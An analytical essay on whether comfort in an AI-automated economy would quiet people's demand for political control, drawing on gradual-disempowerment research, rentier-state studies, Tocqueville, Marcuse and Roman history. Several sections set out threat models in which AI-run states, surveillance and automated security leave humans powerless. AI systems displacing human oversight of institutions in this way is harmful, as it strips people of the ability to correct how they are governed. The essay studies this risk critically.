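# Does material abundance quiet people's demand for control?

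## What is the dispute, and who takes which side?

Political scientists have long asked whether people who live comfortably still want a say in government. An economy in which artificial intelligence does most of the work would raise the question in a more extreme form, because everyone could live comfortably while almost no one had any influence. In this debate, material abundance means that everyone can reliably meet their material needs and ordinary wants, however much more some people have. Control is people's ability, alone or together, to change the decisions and institutions that govern them. The demand for control is the wish for that ability plus the readiness to act on it. The pacification claim is that material comfort lowers this demand.

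A family of four in such an economy has AI systems that grow and deliver its food, maintain its flat, treat its illnesses and teach its children, and a monthly payment covers whatever else the family is likely to want. Neither parent works, because no employer has a use for them. Other AI systems decide how large the payment is, what the school teaches and what the neighbourhood may build. The parents can vote and complain, but neither changes how those systems run. Some writers expect the parents not to mind. Others expect them to spend their free time fighting this, and many think the parents' response will make little difference.

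### Comfort without influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, even if no AI system plans it. Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI instead concerns a sudden event, in which a system escapes control or somebody uses one to do great harm.

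The argument starts from two reasons these institutions serve people tolerably well today. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also cannot run without people, so even a ruler who cares nothing for the population has to keep it fed, schooled and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may do more than elections to keep institutions serving people. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of output. Most consumers can spend because they work, so if AI takes over the work, they will have less influence both as workers and as customers.

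Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law as officials and judges. AI could replace much of each contribution. A government funded by AI profits loses little revenue when citizens don't work, and an automated security force has no officers who might refuse an order.

People could then face either relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, they stay well off in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. They might live on company shares, government redistribution or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. Crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law already is. Kulveit and colleagues compare people's cultural position to that of the Indigenous peoples of North America,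 whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever but who remain marginal in the countries where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI firms outbid them for land and energy.

The family in the flat is a case of relative disempowerment. The claim that material abundance quiets people's demand for control is only interesting for people like them, because there is no dispute that hungry people have reasons to revolt.

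### Wish, action and effect

Someone who asserts that comfort pacifies people could mean any of three things:

- Comfort weakens the wish for control. The parents stop caring who decides what the school teaches, because the school is good.
- Comfort weakens action on the wish. They would like a say, but the evening is pleasant, the meeting is dull and nothing urgent hangs on it.
- Comfort, or the arrangement that supplies it, weakens the effect of action. They organise and march, and the systems run on as before.

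Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. A fall in turnout shows that people act less, but not necessarily that they care less. When a government ignores a huge march, that is evidence about the marchers' leverage, but not about whether they were comfortable. Leverage is the power to make rulers or owners heed a demand by withholding labour, taxes, votes or obedience. The three also affect each other over time. People who learn that marching achieves nothing will probably march less, and after some years they may want less too.

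Writers on AI have mostly argued about whether people's demands for control would still be effective. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, expect protests and public consultations to have less influence as the state needs less cooperation from citizens and gets better at predicting resistance. These writers pay much less attention to whether comfortable people would still bother to protest.

The same imbalance appears in the comparison these writers use most, which is with the rentier state. Such a state is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue, not by taxes on its people's work. The comparison combines the claim that rulers stop listening to citizens they no longer need with the claim that citizens who pay no tax and receive benefits stop pressing their rulers. Kulveit and colleagues mention both, noting that the absence of taxation lowers political engagement, but they build their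 case about AI almost entirely on the state's incentives. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for a kind of robot tax, adopts only the claim about rulers, that governments drawing their revenue from AI capital will lose the incentive to look after people.

That paper also places most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman in abject poverty. This seems inconsistent with the fall in Oman's child deaths from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. The error matters because if oil states only impoverished their people, we could learn nothing about comfortable people from the comparison.

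The claim about rulers and the claim about citizens can each be true without the other. If rulers no longer need people but people still demand control, the government ignores those demands. If people have gone quiet while rulers still need them, the government would give way under pressure, but hardly anyone applies it.

### Why rulers might stop caring

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful actors (states, companies and large bureaucracies) look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten an actor's hold on power by voting or revolting. When AI replaces labour, they argue, the money no longer comes from people, and schools, roads and welfare stop paying for themselves. They expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the curse of oil, because oil can run out and people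 have to extract it, while AI keeps improving and can also replace soldiers and civil servants. They propose the make-up of state revenue as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of it in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

Norway is Drago and Laine's main exception, and they attribute its success to a stable democracy and a capable civil service that were in place before the oil. Some autocracies share their wealth too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, but only Oman built broad public services. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that such differences arise because autocrats share oil money when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt will work against a government with advanced AI.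 A regime that gave in could later return to repression, and with better surveillance and cheap armed drones it might have little to fear from an uprising.

Eibl and Hertog's explanation matters more to the pacification claim than Drago and Laine suggest. If rulers provide material comfort because people threatened them, that comfort depends on a demand someone was ready to act on. Comfort that fully pacified the population would then remove the rulers' reason for providing it.

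For the most part, though, Drago and Laine forecast absolute disempowerment. Their citizens have no wages and depend at best on charity, so the essays leave open what people would do if the charity were generous. Laine, writing alone, comes closer to that case. Laine grants that material comfort need not be the problem with strong enough AI, since a government could pay everyone an income out of the new wealth, but fears a rich and static society. Today outstanding talent is hard to buy, so an outsider with talent and no money can still beat a rich incumbent. Once money can buy superhuman labour in any field, founders and scientists can no longer rise through talent, and those who held capital when the change came keep their lead permanently. Laine's best case resembles a much richer, more unequal and nearly static Norway, where people can aspire only to standing among their own acquaintances.

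In Laine's darker version, a permanent aristocracy rules and most people accept it because their culture teaches them to, much as most of the feudal underclass did. Laine is one of the few writers on the pessimistic side to commit to a view about citizens. That view concerns what people learn to want, so it would apply to badly fed people as well as well-fed ones. But Laine also allows that people with no jobs could put all their time into politics.

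David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks people will still demand control. In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast, he argued that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. In his view, freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth, and "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Drago and Laine argue the same, but Duvenaud predicts that people would not be pacified. If a basic income is a person's only income, the one way to get ahead is to persuade the government to give their own group more, so many citizens would become something like full-time activists.

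Wiblin, the interviewer, pressed Duvenaud on how people could lose political power while having more time and better tools for using it. Duvenaud answered that the extra time and tools would cause the loss, because governments would crack down on such effective activists. States can tolerate road blockades today because most people have to be at work. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had the whole day free, governments would feel forced to restrict protest, and the economy would no longer depend on people moving about freely. On this account, people would still want control and would do more to get it, but the government response would make their efforts ineffective.

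The same interview also contains a calmer picture, in which people enjoy luxury apartments, possibly for a long time, while the machine economy grows around them, with real scarcity returning only later. The two pictures are hard to reconcile, and the difference seems to be whether the income is safe. Duvenaud's activists press the government because it sets their income and because one group's gain may be another's loss. A family with an ample income that no one could change would lack that motive, though it might have others. So his argument counts against the pacification claim mainly where politics can still raise or cut the payment, which could be nearly everywhere. But this is reasoning about incentives, and showing what people on guaranteed incomes do takes a different kind of evidence.

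### Why things might turn out well

The opposing case comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants all work automated as soon as possible. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would push wages down, perhaps below subsistence, but argue that most people would still end up far richer because wages are only one source of income. Children in farming families once had to work, and when machines made their labour unnecessary they went to school and played. Rich countries have raised public social spending from under 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent in the twenty-first. They calculate that if automation multiplied US output tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, the country could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

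Barnett and colleagues use Qatar as their model of the future. Migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce. Only citizens qualify for most benefits, and their minimum pensions are above $5,700 a month. In their model, automation would put all of humanity in the position of Qatari citizens, with machines doing the work that migrants do now. They answer the worry that the wealthy would refuse to share by arguing that the wealthy would have abolished progressive taxation long ago if they could.

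This last argument is better than it may look, since large welfare states have survived the opposition of many rich people. The rich do not get everything they want in countries where most adults work, pay taxes and vote. But Kulveit, Drago, Laine and Duvenaud doubt that majorities would keep the power to overrule them after full automation, so past redistribution cannot settle the matter without some account of what caused it. Qatar is a fair model of comfort, but it is a hereditary monarchy, which makes it a strange example for anybody who cares about control. *Life after work* does not discuss that side of the comparison, though Barnett has elsewhere defended a peaceful loss of human control.

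Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, answers Mechanize by sorting the debate into three views of what holds a decent society together.

The "thin veneer" view is that people's rights and welfare depend on their leverage. Groups won rights when they could strike or revolt, and welfare and democracy still rest on that balance of power. On this view, people will lose these protections if their work is no longer needed. Their spending power will not save them, because a government can withhold the welfare payments they spend, and a small group of owners can replace them as consumers. Giving everyone a share of computing power will not save them either, because people with no other leverage can lose their share to whoever is stronger.

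Leicht places Mechanize in the "deep utopia" camp, which holds that people share once there is enough to share. This view rests on the long rise in redistribution and the expectation that AI will make a good life cheap. Leicht takes the rise in redistribution seriously because it continued even as armies became smaller and more technical, which should have weakened the threat of popular violence. But he sees no structural reason for it to continue, and he doubts that a good life will be as cheap as promised. A 1900 coal miner's standard of living would cost very little today, but nobody can buy it because the goods on sale are now different, better and more expensive.

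Leicht's own "thick veneer" view is that habits and institutions would last for some time after people lost their leverage, and then decay. Redistribution today works between people who hold jobs, face similar risks and can imagine themselves in each other's place. Owners of capital who shared none of this with everyone else would eventually ask why they were paying. He points to the American cuts in foreign aid as proof that spending is not safe even when it costs little and does a lot of good. By the time similar cuts reached people at home, those people would have no means of reversing them.

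The foreign-aid example is weaker than Leicht makes it, since the recipients were foreigners who had never voted in American elections or paid American taxes. It supports the idea that people without leverage are exposed, but it does not show that voters who once had leverage would end up in the same position, which is the part of his view that most needs support. He writes mainly about what the powerful will do. About the public, he guesses that most people would turn down the utopians' bargain if they saw its odds, and he warns that developers who move too fast will meet a backlash. Both suggest that he expects people to demand control at the start, whether or not they still do later.

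### What the industry promised in 2026

AI company leaders have publicly promised abundance. In *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Elon Musk, at a White House appearance in late September, called an age of abundance and "universal high income" the most likely outcome of AI and robotics. On 3 December, Musk told Tesla's shareholders that superintelligence and robots might let anyone have almost anything they want, according to Hu Shujuan (2026) in the Chinese outlet Yicai. His forecasts about work conflict. He said after the White House meeting that jobs would evolve and not disappear, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, but he had earlier said that work would become optional within ten to twenty years. The difference matters greatly for workers' leverage, because people whose work is still necessary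 can withhold it.

The earlier remark appears in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, a July survey of such proposals by Knight (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, a significant fraction of workers will probably need long-term income support, and that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could fund it. Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and prefers public wealth funds or shares of computing power, so that citizens own part of what AI produces. Knight interprets these leaders as seeing basic income as a source of consumer demand and political stability. Using payments to secure stability is the pacification claim as a policy, but the remarks Knight quotes are about income and ownership and do not mention this idea. Altman's proposal comes closest to the question of control,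 but a stake in a fund gives citizens a say in how the fund or the AI systems operate only if the fund's rules grant one.

### Four reasons for silence

If the promises come true and the family in the flat makes no demands, they may be content because they have what they want and a say in running things would add nothing they care about. Duvenaud's apartment dwellers, who have accepted opting out of the economy, fit this description. But people who hadn't noticed they had lost their say would look the same from the outside, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that visible prosperity could mask that loss.

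They may instead want a say but keep quiet because asking is dangerous, which is easy to imagine under the AI-assisted surveillance that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Or they may be able to ask safely but expect nothing to come of it. Duvenaud foresees voters repeatedly electing candidates who promise to keep humans in charge, and finding each time that competition with other countries prevents the winner from doing so. The remaining possibility is that they have stopped wanting what they cannot have, like Laine's feudal underclass.

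Contentment and adjusted wants affect whether people want control, while fear and futility keep them from acting on a wish they still have. One population's silence can suggest several causes at once, as Duvenaud's remark about North Korea shows. He says its people would long ago have changed their government if they had almost any say in it, or if they were not browbeaten or deluded.

Telling these apart requires a change in circumstances. If crowds gather once repression eases, people had been afraid, and if turnout jumps once a vote starts to count, they had thought voting pointless. Contented people would not respond to either change. People who have adjusted their wants are the hardest to identify, because they would sincerely tell an interviewer that they are satisfied and might not respond to a new opportunity at first. Better evidence is whether they wanted a say before they lost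 it, and whether they want one again after having it for a while.

Comfort can also produce more than one of these states in the same person. A monthly payment may make the parents content, but it also gives them something to fear losing, because the government can stop it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that when people live on what the state redistributes, the state gains economic leverage over them.

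## Why might comfort stop people pressing for a say?

The claim that comfort pacifies people is much older than AI. Its best-known source is *Democracy in America* by Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who travelled through the United States in the early 1830s. In the second volume, published in 1840, he considers what could go wrong in societies where people are roughly equal. He makes two arguments about comfort there, which later writers often treat as one.

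### Busy citizens and a kind government

One argument is that people neglect politics because they are busy getting richer. Tocqueville imagines a nation whose taste for comfort has grown faster than its education and its experience of free institutions. Its citizens see fortunes to make, and elections and public meetings take time away from making them. They "willingly loosen their hold" on their rights without being forced. An ambitious man can then take power, and if he looks after prosperity for a while and keeps order, they will ask little more of him. Order matters to them because people absorbed in private business notice that political turmoil disturbs their comfort before they notice that freedom protects it.

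Tocqueville thought the Americans had avoided this danger. They wanted comfort as much as anyone, but they believed freedom was the best way to get and keep it, so they looked after both. The parents in the automated economy would have less reason to believe this, because their income would arrive whatever they did.

But the argument concerns people who are still chasing comfort. Elsewhere in the volume, Tocqueville says that the passion for comfort is strongest among people of middling fortune, who have enough to want more and fear losing what they have. Hereditary aristocrats, whose comforts were never in doubt, hardly thought about them and put their energy into larger undertakings. If abundance is secure, everyone is in this respect more like the aristocrat than the striving shopkeeper, and it is not obvious why they would be too busy for politics. Tocqueville adds that when a king shut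 aristocrats out of government but left them their money, they could sink into pleasure to forget what they had lost. That is probably the closest example in the book to relative disempowerment, and in it the aristocrats lost power before they turned to pleasure.

Tocqueville's other argument, near the end of the volume, is about a government that does too much for people. He describes a mild power that keeps its citizens safe, foresees and supplies their needs, arranges their pleasures and manages their work. It resembles a parent, except that it tries to keep them children for good. They may still elect this government, but they go back to depending on it once they have chosen who will rule them.

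In this account, the harm comes from lack of practice. Tocqueville worried more about small decisions than great ones, because small ones come up every day. People who cannot settle minor local matters for themselves meet constant frustrations, each too slight to resist, and gradually give up exercising their will. Eventually they can't use their vote well either. So a government could provide everything and still avoid the problem, as long as it left people things to run. Tocqueville wanted bodies of private citizens to do part of the administration, along with elected local officers and strong associations, and a free press and independent courts to protect them. For the family in the flat, a real say over what the neighbourhood builds might do more to keep up the habit of self-government than a national election every four years.

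Tocqueville also doubted that the arrangement would last. If citizens voted freely but were dependent in every other part of life, he expected the country either to create freer institutions or to submit to a single master. He was extrapolating from what he saw in France and America, and could not test any of this.

### Wants that fit what is on offer

The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought comfort could also shape what people want. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he called the condition of rich industrial countries a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". He argued that free speech and the right to oppose the government had once helped people criticise and replace a society that kept them poor. When the same society raises their standard of living, opposing it seems useless, especially if opposition also brings tangible disadvantages. People still argue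 about policies, but no longer about the system that produces them.

Marcuse explained this by distinguishing true needs from false ones. True needs include food, clothing and housing. False needs are implanted by powerful interests and keep people toiling and consuming. He counted most of the wish to relax, have fun and buy what advertisements show as false needs. Satisfying a false need can be very pleasant, so people defend the arrangement that satisfies it. When a worker and his boss watch the same television programme and visit the same resorts, Marcuse concluded that the worker had taken on the wants that keep the existing order going, not that class had disappeared. The worker's wants have adjusted like those of Laine's feudal underclass, but through pleasure instead of custom.

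One objection is that somebody has to decide which needs are false. Marcuse accepted that no tribunal has the right to decide this and that individuals must answer for themselves, but he would count their answers only once they were free from manipulation. This makes his theory very hard to test. If a woman says she is happy with her life and has no interest in politics, Marcuse can attribute her answer to the system, and it is unclear what she could say to change his mind.

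Student protests soon provided a rough test of the theory. Within a few years of the book's publication, students in some of the richest countries in history were occupying universities and demanding a say in how they and their societies were run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Herbert Marcuse*, people often called Marcuse the guru of this New Left, a title he rejected. Comfort had plainly not removed these students' wish for control, but they were a minority. Marcuse had also allowed in his introduction both that industrial society could contain any deep change for the foreseeable future and that forces existed which might break it open. He judged only that containment was winning. This position is compatible with the protests, but also with almost any other outcome.

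People who cite Marcuse for the claim that comfort pacifies people tend to leave out his hopes for automation. He wrote that freeing people from having to prove themselves on the market would be one of the greatest achievements of civilisation, and that central control of the production of vital goods could make personal autonomy possible. He objected to a society that used its productivity to create more wants and more unnecessary work. On his account, a family with no jobs and plenty of food might become politically active or passive, depending largely on who shaped its wants.

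### Complaint follows decline

People might also stop watching their institutions even if what they want hasn't changed. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm, a school or a state that serves them gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can try to change it from within by complaining, protesting or voting, which he called voice. Most people don't keep checking on things that work. They overlook small or occasional lapses and think about what to do only after a marked drop in quality.

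This is a less insulting explanation of quiet than Tocqueville's or Marcuse's, since nobody has time to supervise everything.

People can lose control without any drop in quality. If AI systems run a school well while parents lose the power to change it, the parents notice nothing wrong until the school gets worse and their complaints have no effect.

Money also makes it easier for people to leave a failing service instead of pressing for it to improve. Hirschman observed that the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children from a failing state school to a private one, so the school loses the people who would have complained most effectively. A family with an ample income could pay for alternatives to many failing public services, though it could hardly leave the system that pays the income.

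Hirschman saw some benefit in political quiet. Because most citizens normally use only a small part of their political resources, he argued, they can react with unexpected force when something threatens their vital interests. If so, people's silence in good years is weak evidence of what they would do in bad ones. But unused resources are useful only if people still have leverage when they need it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take that leverage away.

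### Is it worth the trouble?

A formula from the study of voting helps to show where these arguments disagree. Riker and Ordeshook, in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (1968), wanted to explain why people vote when a single vote almost never decides an election. In their model, a person acts if

p·B + D > C

Here p is the chance that the person's action changes the outcome, and B is how much the person would gain from the change. D is the satisfaction the person gets from acting whatever the result, for instance from doing their duty. C is the time and money the action takes and the risk it carries. The same calculation applies to joining a campaign or going to a meeting.

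Suppose a mother is thinking of joining a campaign over what the local school teaches. She thinks there is a 2 percent chance that her joining would make it succeed (p = 0.02), and she gets no satisfaction from campaigning itself (D = 0). Both values stay the same throughout.

| Her situation | B | p·B | C | Does she act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before comfort | 1,000 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Comfort halves what she has at stake | 500 | 10 | 15 | No |
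| Comfort also gives her free time | 500 | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Campaigning could cost her benefits | 500 | 10 | 18 | No |

In the last row, she sees a 2 percent chance that the authorities will punish her by stopping benefits worth 500, which adds 10 to her costs. This is an example of what Marcuse meant by the tangible disadvantages of nonconformity. The formula doesn't determine which of these changes will be largest, so we can't tell from theory alone whether comfort makes people quieter or more active.

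Once she has free time, she rejoins the campaign, but the margin in favour of joining is now 2 points instead of the original 5. Someone who finds politics mildly unpleasant, with a D of −3, would have joined before living standards rose but would now stay at home. The same rise in living standards can therefore stop one person taking part while a neighbour stays active.

A 2 percent chance of making the difference is plausible in a small local campaign, but in a national election the chance might be one in ten million. With B at 1,000, p·B is 0.0001, and halving it makes no practical difference. For selfish voters in a large country, comfort could therefore have a noticeable effect only through D or C. Tocqueville's loss of habit and Marcuse's implanted wants both make most sense as explanations of a falling D. For voters who care about everyone else, B can be far larger. If such a voter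 thinks the better candidate is worth 100 to each of 100 million people, B is 10 billion and p·B is 1,000, so even if comfort halved p·B, the voter would still have an excellent reason to vote.

Critics complain that D can explain anything, because one can always say that a person who voted must have had a high D. Riker and Ordeshook conceded that their broad idea of rationality was close to a tautology, but replied that it still asserts that people calculate and that others can understand their calculations. They also used survey questions about civic duty. This is the right remedy, because it measures D separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In 2006, Ordeshook wrote that they had originally aimed to show voters responding logically to how close an election was, and admitted that their data on this were weak.

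### Bread and circuses

Rome is the oldest and most popular example of the claim that comfort pacifies people. Juvenal, a satirist of the early second century AD, sneered that a people who once handed out commands, high offices and legions now anxiously wished only for bread and circuses, meaning free grain and chariot races. People usually quote the line to suggest that emperors bought the public off.

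The historian Bret Devereaux (2024), in *Collections*, points out that Juvenal did not claim this. In the poem the people first lose their votes, then stop caring about public affairs, and are left wishing for food and races. About thirty lines later, Juvenal writes of an unnamed ruler who broke the Romans and brought them under his whip. The order of events is the same as for Tocqueville's excluded aristocrats.

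The history of the grain dole is also evidence against the idea that Romans were bribed into obedience. A law of 123 BC let citizens in the city buy a fixed monthly amount of grain at a low price, and later the grain became free. The ration was five modii a month, about 44 litres of unmilled grain, probably for a whole household. This provided 60 modii a year, but a household needed roughly 100 to 200 for basic calories, so recipients still had to find paid work. The number of recipients peaked at over 300,000 in the 50s BC, when citizens still elected their officials. Julius Caesar cut the number to 150,000, and Augustus, the first emperor, settled on 200,000. If grain had made the Romans obedient, one would expect the men who ended the Republic to have handed out more of it than their predecessors.

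Devereaux thinks the Romans gave up their votes for peace. Civil wars had run, with pauses, from 91 to 31 BC, so almost nobody alive at the end had known the Republic to work well. Tacitus, a senator who wrote about a century after Augustus, gives more weight to food. He says Augustus won over the army with gifts, the people with cheap food and everyone with the pleasures of peace. But he adds that Augustus met no opposition because the most spirited men had died in battle or in the official killings of political enemies. Because comfort, relief and the loss of potential leaders came together, no one can now separate their effects.

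Tacitus also reports that when the election of magistrates passed from the people to the Senate in AD 14, under Augustus's successor Tiberius, the people complained only in idle talk. A sense of futility explains their silence at least as well as comfort does. The emperor had already been choosing the winners of the most important contests, so voters lost much less influence than it seems. In the terms of the formula, p was already low. Voters also lost the bribes that came with the vote, so they were not obviously acting out of comfort. Tacitus says the senators were pleased because they no longer had to bribe anyone.

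The Roman crowd did not fall silent afterwards. The races and the theatre, which supposedly kept people quiet, put thousands of them in front of the emperor, and they used the occasion to shout requests at him. Pliny the Elder says that when Tiberius moved a favourite statue from a public bath to his bedroom, theatre crowds shouted for its return until he put it back. The historian Josephus describes a crowd at the races begging Caligula to lower taxes, after which Caligula had people who were shouting seized and killed. In both stories, the crowds wanted a particular decision changed and did not ask for their elections back.

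Rome therefore shows that a people can lose its elections with little protest and still press its rulers about other things. It cannot show what abundance does, because the Roman poor did not have it. A family living on the grain dole alone would eventually have starved. In Devereaux's account, the dole prevented most bread riots by steadying prices and discouraging hoarding. This removed a reason for unrest that well-fed people would not have in the first place.

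## Do states that live on oil money buy political quiet?

Oil-rich governments can hand out far more than a Roman emperor could, and do it without taxing anyone. Richer countries tend to be more democratic, but hereditary monarchs rule several of the richest oil exporters. Political scientists have studied oil states for half a century, partly because they seem to be an exception to this pattern.

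Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. He meant a state that receives large rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Rents are payments that come from owning something scarce, such as an oil field or a canal, rather than from work. Hazem Beblawi, who edited the best-known book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani in 1987, added that the money must go directly to the state and that only a few people must take part in earning it, while everyone else helps to distribute or spend it. Luciani concluded that people who pay no tax are less likely to ask for representation.

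### How oil money might keep people quiet

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) sorted the explanations that specialists had offered for the lack of democracy in oil states. Only some of them depend on people being content, and the rest would work just as well if people were miserable.

Low taxes give people one less reason to make demands. According to a common account of early modern England and France, rulers who wanted more revenue had to give taxpayers a say in return, and a ruler with oil never has to make that bargain. Ross cites Laurie Brand's study of Jordan, which found that pressure for representation grew after foreign aid and migrants' remittances fell in the 1980s. John Waterbury argued instead that heavy taxation in the Middle East had produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy. The tax argument also doesn't require people to be comfortable,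 since a poor farmer who pays no tax has no tax bill to complain about either.

Generous spending is the explanation closest to the claim that abundance quiets people's demand for control. The government pays for jobs, subsidies and favours, and people who might otherwise have pressed for democracy don't. Ross cites studies that describe this in Saudi Arabia and Libya, and in Mexico, where the oil boom of the 1970s helped prop up one-party rule. But some people may keep quiet only because they fear losing a government job.

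Governments can also use oil money to stop independent organisations from forming, so that people who want a say have nobody to organise with. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments did this deliberately in the 1970s, destroying independent civic institutions and creating others that served the state. Ruth First thought that Libya had no consistent policy to do this, but that the state's businesses left little room for an independent middle class. On either account, people would struggle to organise whether or not they were satisfied.

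Repression keeps people quiet through fear. Ross points out that citizens of oil states may want democracy as much as anyone else, but their governments can use oil money to pay the soldiers and police who stop them. In the Republic of Congo, the government used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up the army and train a special presidential guard. Iran's monarchy also spent much of its oil wealth on the military, but it still fell to a revolution in 1979.

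Finally, oil may bring growth without the social changes that usually come with it. Modernisation theory holds that growth leads to democracy because people stay in school longer and move into factories and offices. As they do, they learn to organise and communicate, and their specialised skills give them bargaining power. Oil can make a country rich without most of its people going through these changes, so they may lack the means to press demands on their government, whatever they think of it.

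Evidence that oil states stay undemocratic therefore supports the pacification claim only if spending, or perhaps low taxation, explains a good part of it.

### What Ross measured

Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to see whether oil exports predicted how democratic a state would be five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. The equation took account of each state's income, its earlier level of democracy, the Muslim share of its population, whether it belonged to the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and the year. Two of its terms matter most here:

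−0.0346 × (oil exports as a percentage of GDP) + 0.922 × (natural logarithm of income per head)

Suppose a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720 finds an oil field and starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. Its economy grows from $34.4 billion to $44.4 billion, and oil exports make up 22.5 percent of the new total. The oil term lowers the country's democracy score by 0.78 points. Average income also rises 29 percent, and the income term raises the score by 0.24. Overall, the score falls by 0.54 points, the figure Ross gives for this case.

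In Ross's equation, countries become more democratic as they get richer, but reliance on oil income makes them less democratic. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the pacification claim, in which comfort quiets people wherever the money comes from. Ross also found that exports of food and other crops did not harm democracy. Rentier theory predicts this, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them or to private firms.

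The oil result is less solid than its fame suggests. When Ross added an indicator for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect was no longer significant in a fixed-effects version, which compares each country only with itself over time. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that oil happens to lie under countries whose history or culture would have kept them undemocratic anyway.

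Ross tested the explanations by adding a measure of each to the equation. If oil works through low taxes, for instance, part of its apparent effect should disappear once the equation includes taxes.

| Explanation | Measure added | Change in oil's estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes | 17% smaller |
| Generous spending | Government consumption as a share of GDP | 7% smaller |
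| Blocked groups | Size of government relative to the economy | None |
| Repression | Military spending as a share of national income | 6% smaller |
| Repression | Soldiers as a share of the labour force | 7% larger |

None of these measures accounts for more than about a sixth of the effect. Taxes account for the most, but their influence on democracy faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one, so people seem to respond to a tax rise quickly or not at all. The influence of spending lasted longer, but spending explains little of oil's effect. It is also a crude measure of comfort, since government consumption includes officials' salaries as well as services that citizens enjoy. Ross found at least limited support for the rentier, repression and modernisation explanations, but his results leave the role of contentment small and uncertain.

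### Regimes that last

Other researchers studied how long regimes survive rather than how democratic they are. Benjamin Smith found in 2004 that oil wealth made regimes in developing countries more durable, even through the collapse in oil prices in the 1980s. The states most dependent on oil saw more protest during the collapse, but their regimes were no more likely to fall. This suggests that the money had been keeping some people from protesting, but that the regimes relied on more than steady payments to survive.

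Morrison (2009), in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, argues that foreign aid, the profits of state companies and other income that governments don't raise through taxes should have the same political effect as oil. Such income makes up about a quarter of government revenue worldwide. Morrison found that between 1973 and 2001 it made dictatorships less likely to become democracies and democracies less likely to become dictatorships.

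The proposed explanation is that dictatorships and democracies face threats from different groups. A dictator fears poor citizens who want more redistribution, and can spend the extra revenue on them. In a democracy, rich people who resent their taxes might support a coup, and the extra revenue lets voters tax them less. In the data, extra revenue went with more social spending in dictatorships and lower taxes on elites in democracies.

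Morrison's result for dictatorships fits the pacification claim. But the model behind it treats a political regime as essentially a way of dividing up resources. It leaves out demands like that of a mother who wants a say in what the local school teaches, so we can't use it to judge whether generous spending would satisfy her. In democracies, moreover, it is the rich whom the money calms.

A regime's survival is only indirect evidence of public opinion. Oil money can pay for an army that deters coups by rival generals or princes, so a dictator may last for decades whatever ordinary people want.

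### Two centuries of data

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this literature in 2011. They used data going back to 1800 to examine how democracy changed within countries as resource income rose and fell. Democracy declined as resource income rose in only eight of the 53 states that relied on resources. The two rose together in 19, and the remaining 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no sign of a resource curse in their statistical tests, which included fixed effects.

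*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reanalysed the same data and objected that a trend within oil states means little without a comparison. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the rest of the world democratised more and faster. The paper also pointed out that governments had little oil money to spend for most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person a year (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until exporting countries' governments took over the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

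The political difference appeared soon afterwards. From 1940 to 1980, countries above and below the $100 threshold moved to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries below it did so more than twice as often as those above it. With a $500 threshold, they did so five times as often.

This timing is good evidence that control of the money matters, because many of these countries were already producing oil before their governments could collect most of the proceeds. But we can't tell from it which use of the money made the difference, since the governments could now afford both more hospitals and more police.

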